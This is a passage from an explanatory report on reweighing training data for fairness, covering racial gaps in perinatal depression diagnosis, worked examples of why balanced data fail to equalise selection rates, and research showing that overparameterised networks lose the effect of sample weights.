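Diagnoses appear to undercount depression among Black women. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked survey answers from 1,216 Medicaid patients in Michigan to their insurance claims. All had reported symptoms. After the sample was weighted to represent the state's patients, 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women had a recorded diagnosis. The difference did not shrink between 2016 and 2020. If depression were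 equally common in both groups, this gap in diagnosis would make White women's recorded rate 1.6 times that of Black women. The gap could therefore explain much of the difference in the earlier Medicaid data.

Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, examined 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system. Black, Hispanic and Asian women were more likely than White women to be screened, but their odds of a diagnosis were 0.60, 0.51 and 0.16 times those of White women. The records do not show who was actually depressed, but the pattern suggests that many cases go undiagnosed after screening, so unequal screening may not be the main reason for the gap in diagnoses.

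However, Hall and colleagues cite a survey by Haight and colleagues in seven US jurisdictions that found no racial difference in the diagnoses that women reported. Hall and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have reported depression that no clinician had diagnosed. The survey did find a large difference in treatment. According to Columbia Public Health, 67% of White respondents with symptoms received mental health treatment, compared with 37% of Black and Hispanic respondents.

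Questionnaires can also be inaccurate. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis. If the same is true of their own patients, the true difference between the groups is larger than the labels show, and reweighing moves the predictions further from the truth.

The evidence favours reweighing for diagnosis labels but not for questionnaire labels. Even with diagnosis labels, it can correct only part of the problem. More than half of the White women with symptoms in Michigan had no diagnosis, so the diagnosis rate is too low even in the better-recorded group. Reweighing gives more weight to the Black women who have a diagnosis, but those without one are still labelled healthy. If diagnosed women have more contact with doctors, the model may learn to recognise that contact instead of depression.

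### Reweighing in other clinical models

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, describe a hospital that considered reweighing for a postpartum depression model and decided against it. The hospital wanted to offer at-risk women low-risk help such as education and social support, so missing a case was worse than a false alarm. On its 2019 records, at a cut-off of 30%, the candidates performed as follows:

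| Model | Share of cases found | Share of flagged women who were cases | Non-White selection rate divided by White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 48% | 0.40 |
| Retrained without race | 94% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Reweighed using the hospital's recorded rates | 66% | 75% | 0.49 |

Reweighing equalized selection rates no better than retraining without race did, and the reweighed model missed far more cases. The hospital chose the model trained without race, partly because clinicians might not know how to interpret race as a reason for a prediction.

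The weights alone probably do not explain the missed cases. They keep the overall rate of positive labels constant, yet judging by these figures, the reweighed model flagged about 9% of women, compared with 13% for the model without race. All three models ranked patients about equally well, so a lower cut-off might have caught many of the missed cases.

Liu and colleagues also suspected that the hospital's recorded rates reflected who received treatment rather than who was depressed, so they tried two versions of reweighing based on a depression rate of one in seven from the medical literature. Both versions found 71% to 72% of cases in the 2019 records, still far fewer than the model without race.

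A correction that suits one population may also not suit another. In the hospital's 2019 data, the recorded rate for non-White women was about half that for White women, but in a second set of records, from a research network, the two rates were almost equal. In that second set, the original model flagged non-White women 0.93 times as often as White women, and the model reweighed with observed rates flagged them 1.35 times as often.

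Results for other conditions are also mixed. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review, reports that after reweighing, a model of deaths in intensive care had a gap of only 1.6 points in false negative rates. In a model of health-care costs, reweighing halved the average of four unfairness measures, from 0.12 to 0.06.

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* found that reweighing by language created a disparity where there had been none. The ratio of true positive rates between patients who did not speak English and those who did rose from 0.91 to 1.35. Reweighing by race reduced racial disparities, but reweighing by the deprivation of patients' neighbourhoods made them worse.

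### Checks and alternatives

Ionescu and colleagues advise developers to check group sizes and base rates before reweighing, and compare each group's error rates before and after. They consider reweighing suitable when the groups should have equal selection rates and there is evidence that bias has given one group too many positive decisions and the other too few. If the aim is equal error rates, they suggest methods that target those rates directly, such as separate cut-offs for each group, although they did not test any.

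*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which concerns treatment for opioid addiction, is more favourable to reweighing. It calls reweighing a reasonable first option when groups are unevenly represented in the data, because it is easy to add to ordinary training. In the simulation, however, reweighing did almost nothing when the groups had equal base rates and did the most harm to a small group with a high base rate, which suggests that uneven representation alone is not a good enough reason to use it.

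Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for each group's results instead of requiring equal results. For example, a hospital could require its model to find at least 80% of cases in every group and accept more false alarms as a result. Because the total number of patients flagged is not fixed, one group does not have to lose when another gains, but this is practical only if the hospital can help the additional patients.

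A floor based on recorded diagnoses would still ignore women whose depression nobody diagnosed. Wong and colleagues dealt with this by changing the label from diagnoses to questionnaire results. The review of clinical models describes a similar change, in which researchers predicted other indicators of health instead of medical spending. This brought the groups' health outcomes closer together.

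## Why balanced training data do not ensure equal selection rates

A discrimination score of zero in the weighted training data does not guarantee a score of zero in the model's predictions. Kamiran and Calders show that their weights bring the score of the training data to exactly zero, and they write that "on this balanced dataset the discrimination-free classifier is learned." But the model is used on people, who carry no weights, and this would matter even with a perfect learner. A cut-off in the decision rule can also turn equal average probabilities into unequal decisions, and the learner may be unable to represent the pattern in the weighted data.

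### New people carry no weights

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of A and 40% of B have a favourable label, like the men and women among the ten job applicants. The only feature is whether a person passed a test. In both groups, 90% of the people with a favourable label and 20% of those with an unfavourable one passed.

A model that minimises errors accepts everyone who passed. In the weighted data, both groups have a favourable rate of 60%, so the share who passed is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% in each. Among the actual applicants, the shares are different:

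| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in the weighted data | 62% | 62% | 0 points |
| Selected in reality | 76% | 48% | 28 points |

Reweighing doesn't change any decisions in this example. With these base rates, reweighing is equivalent to moving the cut-off of an ideal model that knows S from 50% to 73% for group A and 31% for group B. In group A, people who passed have a 95% chance of a favourable label and people who failed have a 33% chance. In group B, the chances are 75% and 8%. None of these chances falls between the old cut-off and the group's new one.

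The example is artificial, but the mechanism is general. The weights do not alter the distribution of features among people with the same group and label. A model therefore has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each group in the weighted data as in reality, and only the mix of labels differs. If p is the overall base rate and pₛ is the base rate of group s, then

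selection rate in reality − selection rate in the weighted data = (pₛ − p)(TPRₛ − FPRₛ)

Group A's selection rate is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, higher in reality than in the weighted data, and group B's is 14 points lower. These differences grow as the model gets better at separating favourable from unfavourable cases. If a model predicted every label correctly, the gap in selection rates between the groups would be zero in the weighted data and 40 points in reality. To select both groups equally in reality, a useful model has to select group B more often than group A in the weighted data, and balancing the data does not train it to do that.

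Whether the 28-point gap counts as discrimination depends on the measure and on the labels. The model has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It therefore satisfies error-rate parity and cannot also satisfy demographic parity, like one of the models in Bargh and colleagues' bank example. If the labels are right, there is a good case for leaving the model unchanged, but if they reflect an employer's prejudice, the gap is part of what reweighing was supposed to remove.

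*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a related conflict. Suppose that at any given score, such as 0.7, the same share of each group has a favourable label. If the scores also had the same distribution in both groups, the groups would have the same overall share of favourable labels. A score therefore cannot have both properties when the groups' base rates differ.

### The remaining gap in a simulation

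The simulation by Ionescu and colleagues nearly isolates this problem. Their logistic regression had the same form as the formula that generated the data, and it could use group membership. Even so, reweighing only halved the gap in selection rates.

The reported error rates show why. When a minority had a base rate of 13.5% and the majority 10%, the reweighed model's false negative rates were 36.8% for the minority and about 38.9% for the majority. Its false positive rates work out at about 3.0% and 3.2%. In the weighted data, where both groups have a base rate of 10.7%, these error rates imply a selection rate of about 9.4% for each group. With the real base rates, they imply 11.1% for the minority and 9.0% for the majority. Almost all of the remaining 2.1-point gap in selection rates therefore comes from applying the model to unweighted data, so a better learner would not have helped.

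### Weights that would equalize selection rates

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) ask which training data would lead an ordinary learner to the most accurate model with equal selection rates in the original population. Like reweighing, their method changes only the share of each combination of group and label. It starts from the cut-off H that the best fair model would use for a group, multiplies the share of the group's favourable records by 1 − H and the share of its unfavourable records by H, then rescales the shares. A person whose original probability of a favourable label was H then has a probability of 50% in the new data, so a learner with the usual cut-off of 50% makes the same decisions as the fair model.

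The result can look very different from balanced data. Suppose that the test in the example has a continuous score instead of a pass mark. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people with a favourable label score 2 points higher on average. For an ideal model that knows S, the three versions of the training data work out as follows:

| Training data | Favourable labels, A and B | Equivalent cut-offs, A and B | Selected in reality, A and B | Gap |
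|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% and 40% | 50% and 50% | 84% and 38% | 46 points |
| Reweighed | 60% and 60% | 73% and 31% | 75% and 48% | 27 points |
| Zeng and colleagues' proportions | 36% and 82% | 87.5% and 12.5% | 63% and 63% | 0 points |

The training data that produce equal selection rates have a discrimination score of −46 points. A developer who checked only these data would conclude that they were heavily biased against group A.

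A developer can calculate Kamiran and Calders' weights from the counts of groups and labels, but she cannot calculate these proportions that way because they depend on how the features are distributed. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm finds them by repeatedly resampling the data, training a model, measuring the gap in its decisions and adjusting the proportions. Their theorem also assumes continuous features, so it does not cover the pass-or-fail test. With that test, no weights can make a model select equal shares of both groups unless it accepts everyone, accepts nobody or makes some decisions at random.

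### From probabilities to decisions

Many learners predict probabilities, which a cut-off turns into decisions. If a logistic regression includes S as a feature and is fitted without a penalty, its average predicted probability for each group equals that group's rate of favourable labels in the training data. After reweighing, the groups therefore have equal average probabilities in the weighted data, but the share of each group above the cut-off can still differ.

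Suppose that everyone in one group has a 0.6 probability of a positive label, while half of the other group has a probability of 0.9 and half has 0.3. Both groups average 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone in the first group and half of the second. A cut-off of 0.7 selects nobody in the first group and half of the second.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Retiring ΔDP* that the gap in average probabilities can be no larger than the average size of the gap in selection rates across all cut-offs from 0 to 1. It can be much smaller because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, the first group's selection rate is 50 points higher at cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.6, and 50 points lower between 0.6 and 0.9.

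Han and colleagues also trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average probabilities. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions still differed. They therefore propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which is zero only if selection rates are equal at every cut-off. In the example, this area is 0.3. This stricter measure is useful when the cut-off is likely to change, for instance because a college has a different number of places each year. When they re-evaluated existing fairness methods with their measures, they found a stronger conflict between fairness and accuracy than earlier work had suggested.

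Kamishima and colleagues give an example in which the cut-off is the only source of the gap. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and both groups have the same base rate, so reweighing would leave the data unchanged. There is one feature. In the minority, 50% of people with a favourable label have it, compared with 20% of people with an unfavourable one. In the majority, the shares are 40% and 30%. The model knows all these probabilities exactly and accepts anyone with a probability of at least 50%. Its selection rates depend heavily on the shared base rate:

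| Base rate in both groups | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 55% | 36.5% | 100% |

The feature is only weakly predictive for people in the majority, so their probabilities stay close to the base rate. At a base rate of 40%, their probabilities are 47% with the feature and 36% without it, and the model rejects them all. At a base rate of 55%, the probabilities are 62% and 51%, and the model accepts them all. A lottery that gave each person a chance of acceptance equal to their probability would select equal shares of both groups at any base rate, but few employers or banks would decide that way.

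### Patterns the model cannot represent

A learning algorithm chooses among models of a certain form, and the best of these may treat groups unequally even when the training data are balanced.

Suppose that men make up 70% of a dataset and that half of the men and half of the women are suitable for a job. Reweighing then gives everyone a weight of one. The suitable men are exactly those with a university degree, and the suitable women are exactly those with a vocational certificate. Half of the men also have the certificate and 10% of the women have a degree, but whether a man has the certificate or a woman has a degree is unrelated to their suitability.

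A decision tree limited to one test is most accurate when it tests for the degree. It then classifies all the men and half of the women correctly, or 85% of people, compared with 65% if it tested for the certificate. The tree accepts 50% of the men and 10% of the women. A larger tree could test for sex first, then for the degree among men and the certificate among women, and it would accept half of each group.

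The gap comes from a restriction on the learner, which favours the pattern that holds for the larger group. The cut-off does not cause it, because the smaller tree's probabilities already average 59% for men and 29% for women. Missing weights do not cause it either, because the training data and the population are the same.

### Model-based and actual independence

Kamishima and colleagues distinguish two ways that predictions can be independent of S. Model-based independence means that the labels are independent of S if each is drawn at random with the probability the model gives it. Actual independence means that the decisions the model makes about real people, after applying the cut-off, are independent of S.

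They illustrate the difference with a geometric picture. Each point in a space stands for one joint distribution of the features, sensitive attribute and label. A horizontal plane contains the distributions that the learner's models can represent, and a vertical plane contains those in which the label is independent of the sensitive attribute. The distributions with both properties lie on the line where the planes cross. The true distribution usually lies on neither plane.

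Ordinary training finds the point on the horizontal plane closest to the true distribution. In-processing looks for the closest point on the line. Pre-processing first moves the data to the vertical plane, and an ordinary learner then finds a model on the horizontal plane.

Models that satisfy actual independence lie on a different vertical plane, so a model can lie on one plane but not the other. The position of this plane depends on the model and its decision rule as well as the data, so Kamishima and colleagues expect that pre-processing will not achieve actual independence unless the developer specifies the classifier.

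They attribute the difference between the two kinds of independence to the cut-off and to what they call model bias, the difference between the model's distribution and the true one. For models that also describe how features are distributed, model bias covers two problems. The first is that the model may have the wrong form, as in the example of the small tree. The second is that a model that assumes equal base rates gets the distribution of features wrong in each group, even if its form is otherwise perfect. This second problem is again due to missing weights and does not come from the learner.

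### Tests on census data

Kamishima and colleagues wanted to explain the success of an older technique, the two-naive-Bayes method that Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published in 2010. It has these steps:

1. Train a separate naive Bayes classifier for each group.
2. Apply the classifiers to the training records and measure the discrimination score of their decisions.
3. If the score is above zero, change the counts of favourable and unfavourable labels slightly. When the classifiers accept too few people overall, raise the deprived group's favourable count. Otherwise, lower the favoured group's.
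4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score reaches zero.

Like reweighing, the method changes only the label counts that the classifiers use. It keeps adjusting them until the decisions are balanced, whereas reweighing stops when the counts are balanced.

Kamishima and colleagues compared it with a version that has model-based independence, in which both groups' classifiers use the overall rate of favourable labels. Reweighing would produce the same classifiers, apart from a small adjustment for rare feature values, because it changes the label rates but not the distribution of features within each group and label. This version is therefore a direct test of reweighing with one naive Bayes classifier per group.

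They also tested two versions of a logistic regression with a fairness penalty. One version calculates the penalty from the predicted probabilities and the other from the decisions. A further method adds a constant to each group's scores and chooses the constants that equalize selection rates. The data were 15,696 records from Census Income and 60,420 from the Dutch census, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and the results come from five-fold cross-validation. Scores are in percentage points:

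| Method | Independence | Census Income: accuracy | Score | Dutch census: accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes without S | None | 82.0% | 34.8 | 78.7% | 15.9 |
| One naive Bayes per group, overall label rate | Model-based | 82.0% | 16.0 | 80.8% | 34.6 |
| Calders and Verwer's method | Actual | 82.5% | 0.0 | 75.7% | −0.3 |
| Logistic regression without S | None | 86.2% | 17.2 | 81.9% | 17.1 |
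| With penalty on probabilities | Model-based | 81.4% | 5.6 | 79.0% | 16.1 |
| With penalty on decisions | Actual | 82.8% | 0.8 | 71.6% | 0.1 |
| With a constant for each group | Actual | 84.0% | 0.0 | 77.8% | −0.1 |

Although its label counts were perfectly balanced, the version equivalent to reweighing left a gap of 16 points on Census Income and almost 35 on the Dutch census. The Dutch gap is more than twice that of ordinary naive Bayes, but this doesn't show that balancing the counts widened it, because the ordinary classifier could not use sex. Kamiran and Calders' decision tree also had a gap of about 35 points on the Dutch data when it used sex, and 18 when it did not.

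Comparing the two penalties shows the effect of the cut-off more directly. Both use the features of actual people, so missing weights cannot affect the comparison. On the Dutch census, penalizing unequal probabilities left 16.1 points of discrimination in the decisions, while penalizing unequal decisions left 0.1. The comparison is imperfect because the second penalty was more than 300 times as strong. Kamishima and colleagues could not make the first penalty much stronger without the model putting everyone in the same class. With that penalty, the model already predicted a high income for only 5% of people in Census Income, where 23.5% had one.

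Enforcing actual independence usually lowered accuracy, by up to about ten percentage points for the penalty on decisions in the Dutch data, but this accuracy was measured against the recorded labels. In a separate experiment, Kamishima and colleagues generated artificial data with two labels for each person, a fair one unrelated to S and an unfair one partly related to it, and trained models only on the unfair labels. Ordinary logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. With a separate constant for each group, it matched 93.3% and 92.2%. If recorded labels are biased in this way, part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from predictions that match the fair labels better.

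All the methods in the table that aim for independence use S to make predictions, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid. The results show that a developer can close the gap in decisions, but not that they can do so without using S for prediction.

### Changing the labels instead

Massaging changes labels but not features, so the people in the training data still resemble the people the model will assess. Any remaining gap in selection rates must come from the learning algorithm, its decision rule or chance.

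Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, give a formula for this gap. A group's selection rate equals its share of favourable labels, plus false positives, minus false negatives, both as shares of the whole group. The discrimination score of a model's predictions on its training data is therefore

score of the predictions = score of the labels + error bias

where the error bias is the favoured group's false positives minus its false negatives, less the same difference for the deprived group. Even if massaging has reduced the first term to zero, the error bias remains.

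They tested this on artificial data from a model of Census Income in which the population had a score of 13 points. They generated 100 training sets of each size, massaged the labels and trained a decision tree. With 10,000 records, massaging reduced the labels' score to almost zero, but the tree's predictions still had a score of 6.1 points, compared with 13.8 for a tree trained on the original labels. When they also flipped some of the tree's decisions at random to reduce the error bias, the score fell to 1.3.

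The researchers repeated the procedure with a method that changes the features in the training data to reveal less about S. The training data again had a score close to zero, and they again corrected the error bias, but the predictions had a score of 10.7 points. The model was applied to new people's unaltered features, so correcting its errors on the altered data did not correct its decisions about those people.

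Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who want a guarantee should change only the labels during pre-processing. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which shows that doing this is sufficient but not that it is necessary. In theory, Zeng and colleagues' proportions can also lead to equal selection rates without changing any labels.

The guarantee is also weak. It limits how far the score for new people can exceed the score on the training data, but the limit loosens as the learner has more models to choose from. With 10,000 people in two equal groups and a margin of 5 points, the limit rules nothing out once there are 12 or more possible models, and even a small decision tree can take far more forms than that. A flexible learner may also fit every training label, which makes its error bias on the training data zero, and the formula then gives no indication of how the model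 will treat new people.

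## Models that fit their training data perfectly and stop responding to weights

A weight sets how much an error on one record counts relative to errors on the others, so it matters only if the model has to make errors somewhere. The one-test decision tree from the previous section has to misclassify either half of the women, by testing for a degree, or half of the men, by testing for a certificate. It tests for a degree because men make up 70% of the data. If the developer gives each woman's record a weight above 2.33 (70% divided by 30%), the errors on women count for more and the tree tests for a certificate instead. The larger tree, which tests for sex first, makes no errors, so reweighing the data does not change it.

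Like the larger tree, many neural networks can fit every training label, because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough adjustable parameters to do so. A balanced training set then guarantees very little, because any model that fits every label has a discrimination score of zero in the weighted data, even one trained without weights. How the model treats new people depends on where its decision boundary runs between the training records, and the weights influence the boundary's position less as training continues.

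### Two training records

Suppose a logistic regression learns from one negative record at x = −1 and one positive record at x = 1. Its log-odds for the positive label are wx + b, so the boundary between negative and positive predictions is at x = −b/w. Without weights, the boundary is at 0, halfway between the records. If the positive record has a weight of 10, the loss is

10 · ln(1 + e^−(w + b)) + ln(1 + e^−(w − b))

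When w is large, ln(1 + e^−m) is almost the same as e^−m. The best b for a given w then satisfies 10e^−(w + b) = e^−(w − b), which gives b = 0.5 · ln(10), or about 1.15. The boundary is therefore at about

x = −0.5 · ln(10)/w

The weight has moved the boundary towards the negative record, so the model gives more new cases a positive prediction. But both training records are already on the correct side, and the learner can always reduce the loss further by increasing w. As w grows, b stays near 1.15 and the boundary drifts back towards 0. With w and b starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, this takes roughly the following number of steps:

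| Coefficient w | Boundary | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.23 | 250 |
| 10 | −0.12 | 35,000 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 770 million |

Multiplying e^−m by 10 is the same as reducing m by ln(10), or about 2.3. A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the log-odds by 2.3, however large they are. This matters a lot when the model's log-odds are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds.

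Data are linearly separable if some straight boundary puts every record on the correct side. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that, for linear models trained on such data with the logistic loss and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest record. As the parameters grow, the records nearest the boundary account for almost all of the remaining loss, so they alone determine the boundary's direction. The difference from the maximum-margin boundary shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. If the model has a constant term such as b, the theorem treats it as the coefficient of an extra feature that always equals 1. This makes the margin slightly different from the usual one, but both definitions give a boundary at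 0 in the two-record example.

The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the records are, not how many there are. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain why weights have no effect in the limit. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating a record, and copies in the same place leave the margin unchanged. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the result for any positive weights within fixed bounds. Weights change how fast a linear model approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. The model can approach it faster if the weights are largest for the records nearest the boundary.

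These proofs cover linear models, but deep networks show a similar tendency. *Position* (2026) summarises work by Lyu and Li in which the margins of image classifiers kept growing after the networks had fitted all their training data.

### Cats, dogs and class weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first showed the effect in realistic networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 image collection. They tried 17 settings of the class weights, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Class weights depend only on the label, whereas the weights in reweighing depend on both group and label.

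Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. This effect faded, and for most settings the share of images labelled as dogs eventually became indistinguishable from the share without weights. The networks also largely agreed about individual images. When Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each setting, on average 82% of the 17 settings agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. Majority voting inflates the 82% figure, but there is no sign that the weights added much disagreement.

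They then varied the training:

- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect of the weights. It stops the parameters from growing without limit.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Dropout does not penalise large parameters.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in a larger network. When the researchers removed it, the effect faded as before. They could not explain this fully.
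- **Subsampling** one class, by deleting some of its images, did change the predictions. The networks then favoured the other class, and weights intended to compensate did not restore the balance.

In another test, they gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. The network memorised these labels, even though no sensible rule fits them, and the weights still had little effect. This matters for fairness because the labels in hiring or loan records are often wrong too, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit prejudiced decisions as exactly as sound ones.

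The effect of the weights can take much longer to fade than ordinary training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT (adapt it to a task) for three or four epochs, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore substantially affect a model trained for the usual number of epochs, although the size of the effect depends on when training stops.

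Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiment with three runs per setting and found that the weights' effect had disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of it when the training data contained equal numbers of cats and dogs, but made no difference when the numbers were unequal, which is when a developer is most likely to want weights.

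### Group weights and model size

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied weights that depend on both group and label. They trained networks to predict whether celebrities in the CelebA photographs had blond hair. Few of the men did, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. The researchers gave each of the four combinations of sex and hair colour the same total weight. These weights differ from Kamiran and Calders', but they also make group and label independent in the weighted data.

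Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the four combinations. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in the training data and 25.6% in the test data. Wider networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%, even as their average error fell. The worst group was blond men, the smallest of the four. Without weights, worst-group error was high at every network size, so weights helped only the models that were too small to fit all the training data.

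The large networks had memorised the blond men in the training data without learning to recognise other blond men. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that overparameterised models tend towards solutions that memorise as few records as possible. Their simulations used 3,000 artificial records with two kinds of feature. The core features relate to the label but are noisy, while the spurious features indicate, almost without noise, an attribute that matches the label in 90% of the records. A model that relies on the spurious features has to memorise the other 10%, or 300 records. The best rule based on the core features is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on them has to memorise about 480 records. Weighting the records does not change these counts, so the spurious features still require less memorisation. If the attribute matched the label in only half of the records, a model that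 relied on it would have to memorise 1,500. When the groups were balanced in this way in the simulations, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones.

The researchers also proved that in a simplified linear setting, where about one record in 2,000 belongs to the minority, a sufficiently overparameterised model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. A small model trained with weights can keep this error below a quarter.

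Worst-group error differs from the discrimination score, and this research does not test Kamiran and Calders' exact weights. But the mathematical argument applies to any fixed positive weights. If a linear model can fit all its training records, reweighing changes its selection rates only until training converges.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

One response is to let the weights change during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss, instead of the average loss over everyone:

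minimise, over all models, the largest of the groups' average losses

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that suits large networks. It starts with equal weights for the groups and repeats these steps:

1. Draw some training records and calculate their loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the group they come from by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
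3. Move the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, by a distance proportional to the group's weight.

A group that the model fits poorly therefore gains weight until the model fits it better. But once the model fits every record, all the losses are close to zero, so the largest barely differs from the average.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary, unweighted training on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. They used each method with standard settings, with much stronger L2 regularisation, and with early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

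| Settings | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: group DRO | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 regularisation | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, group DRO did not help with standard settings but helped a great deal with the other two. Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy, because an unweighted model that cannot avoid errors makes most of them in small groups. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO improved accuracy by 17 points even though the network had fitted all its training data, so the weights still had some effect when training ended.

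Fixed weights also worked fairly well once the researchers had tuned the L2 penalty and the stopping time. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with fixed weights and 88.9% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9% with both methods. On MultiNLI, where a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another, fixed weights lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%, because they made the model concentrate on one rare group at the expense of others. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%.

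*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows why changing the weights during training does not solve the problem by itself. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The theory covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the records' losses, including group DRO, as long as each weight converges to a positive value.

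The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more features than records. Every training step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training records' feature vectors. If no record's vector is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so training converges to the same parameters whatever the weights, and the weights change only the steps taken to reach them. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

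They also proved that mild regularisation is not enough. If a very wide regularised network still reaches a training loss of ε, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unregularised network by at most a constant times √ε. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to leave noticeable training errors, as it was in the successful CelebA runs.

These theorems assume that the model is linear or an extremely wide network, and that training never stops. Real networks can behave differently, and early stopping violates the assumption about training. But Zhai and colleagues cite comparisons on practical tasks in which weighting methods usually did no better than ordinary training, even with early stopping.

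Early stopping and L2 regularisation also make the strength of the fairness correction depend on settings not directly related to fairness. Kamiran and Calders' formula determines the exact weights, but not how much of their effect remains in the trained model. A developer has to measure this on held-out records that include the sensitive attribute.

### Deleting records

Deleting records changes which points the model has to fit, so the effect can last. In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues cut each of the four combinations in CelebA to the size of the smallest. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with weights on all the data. Average error was about 11% for both.

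Duplicating records does not have this advantage, because the copies are identical to the originals. Uniform sampling works much like weighting in small models, but when a network fits all its training data, sampling affects it only by leaving records out. Massaging changes the labels, so such a network fits the corrected labels.

Deletion can discard much of a dataset. A developer using deletion alone would have to remove roughly 2,700 high-earning men and 8,800 low-earning women from Census Income, nearly a quarter of the dataset, to give both sexes the overall rate of 24% high earners. The loss is greater when one combination of group and outcome is very rare, because its size then limits how much of the rest the developer can keep.

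### Losses that keep weights effective

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the loss function, not the size of the model. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially as a record's margin, its log-odds in favour of the correct label, grows. This is why a weight of 10 shifts the margin by only a fixed 2.3 points. They replace the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight then changes the ratio between the records' margins, and this ratio persists as the parameters grow.

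In the two-record example, the limiting boundary with the loss 1/m minimises 10/(w + b) + 1/(w − b) for a fixed value of w² + b². The solution is (w + b)/(w − b) = ∛10, or about 2.15. This puts the boundary at −0.37, and further training does not move it.

The cube root reduces a weight's influence. In a theoretical setting with one common and one rare class, Wang and colleagues proved that the rare class should have a weight of about τ³ instead of the usual τ, where τ is the ratio of common to rare records. A developer who combined this loss with Kamiran and Calders' formula would therefore probably need larger weights than the formula gives.

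They tested the loss on a small sample of CelebA in which the rarest combination had only 33 photographs. All the networks fitted their training data completely. Average accuracy here is for a test set with equal numbers from each combination:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-type loss, no weights | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Logistic-type loss, weights | 79.3% | 43.1% |
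| Polynomial loss, weights | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Logistic-type loss, group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial loss, group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
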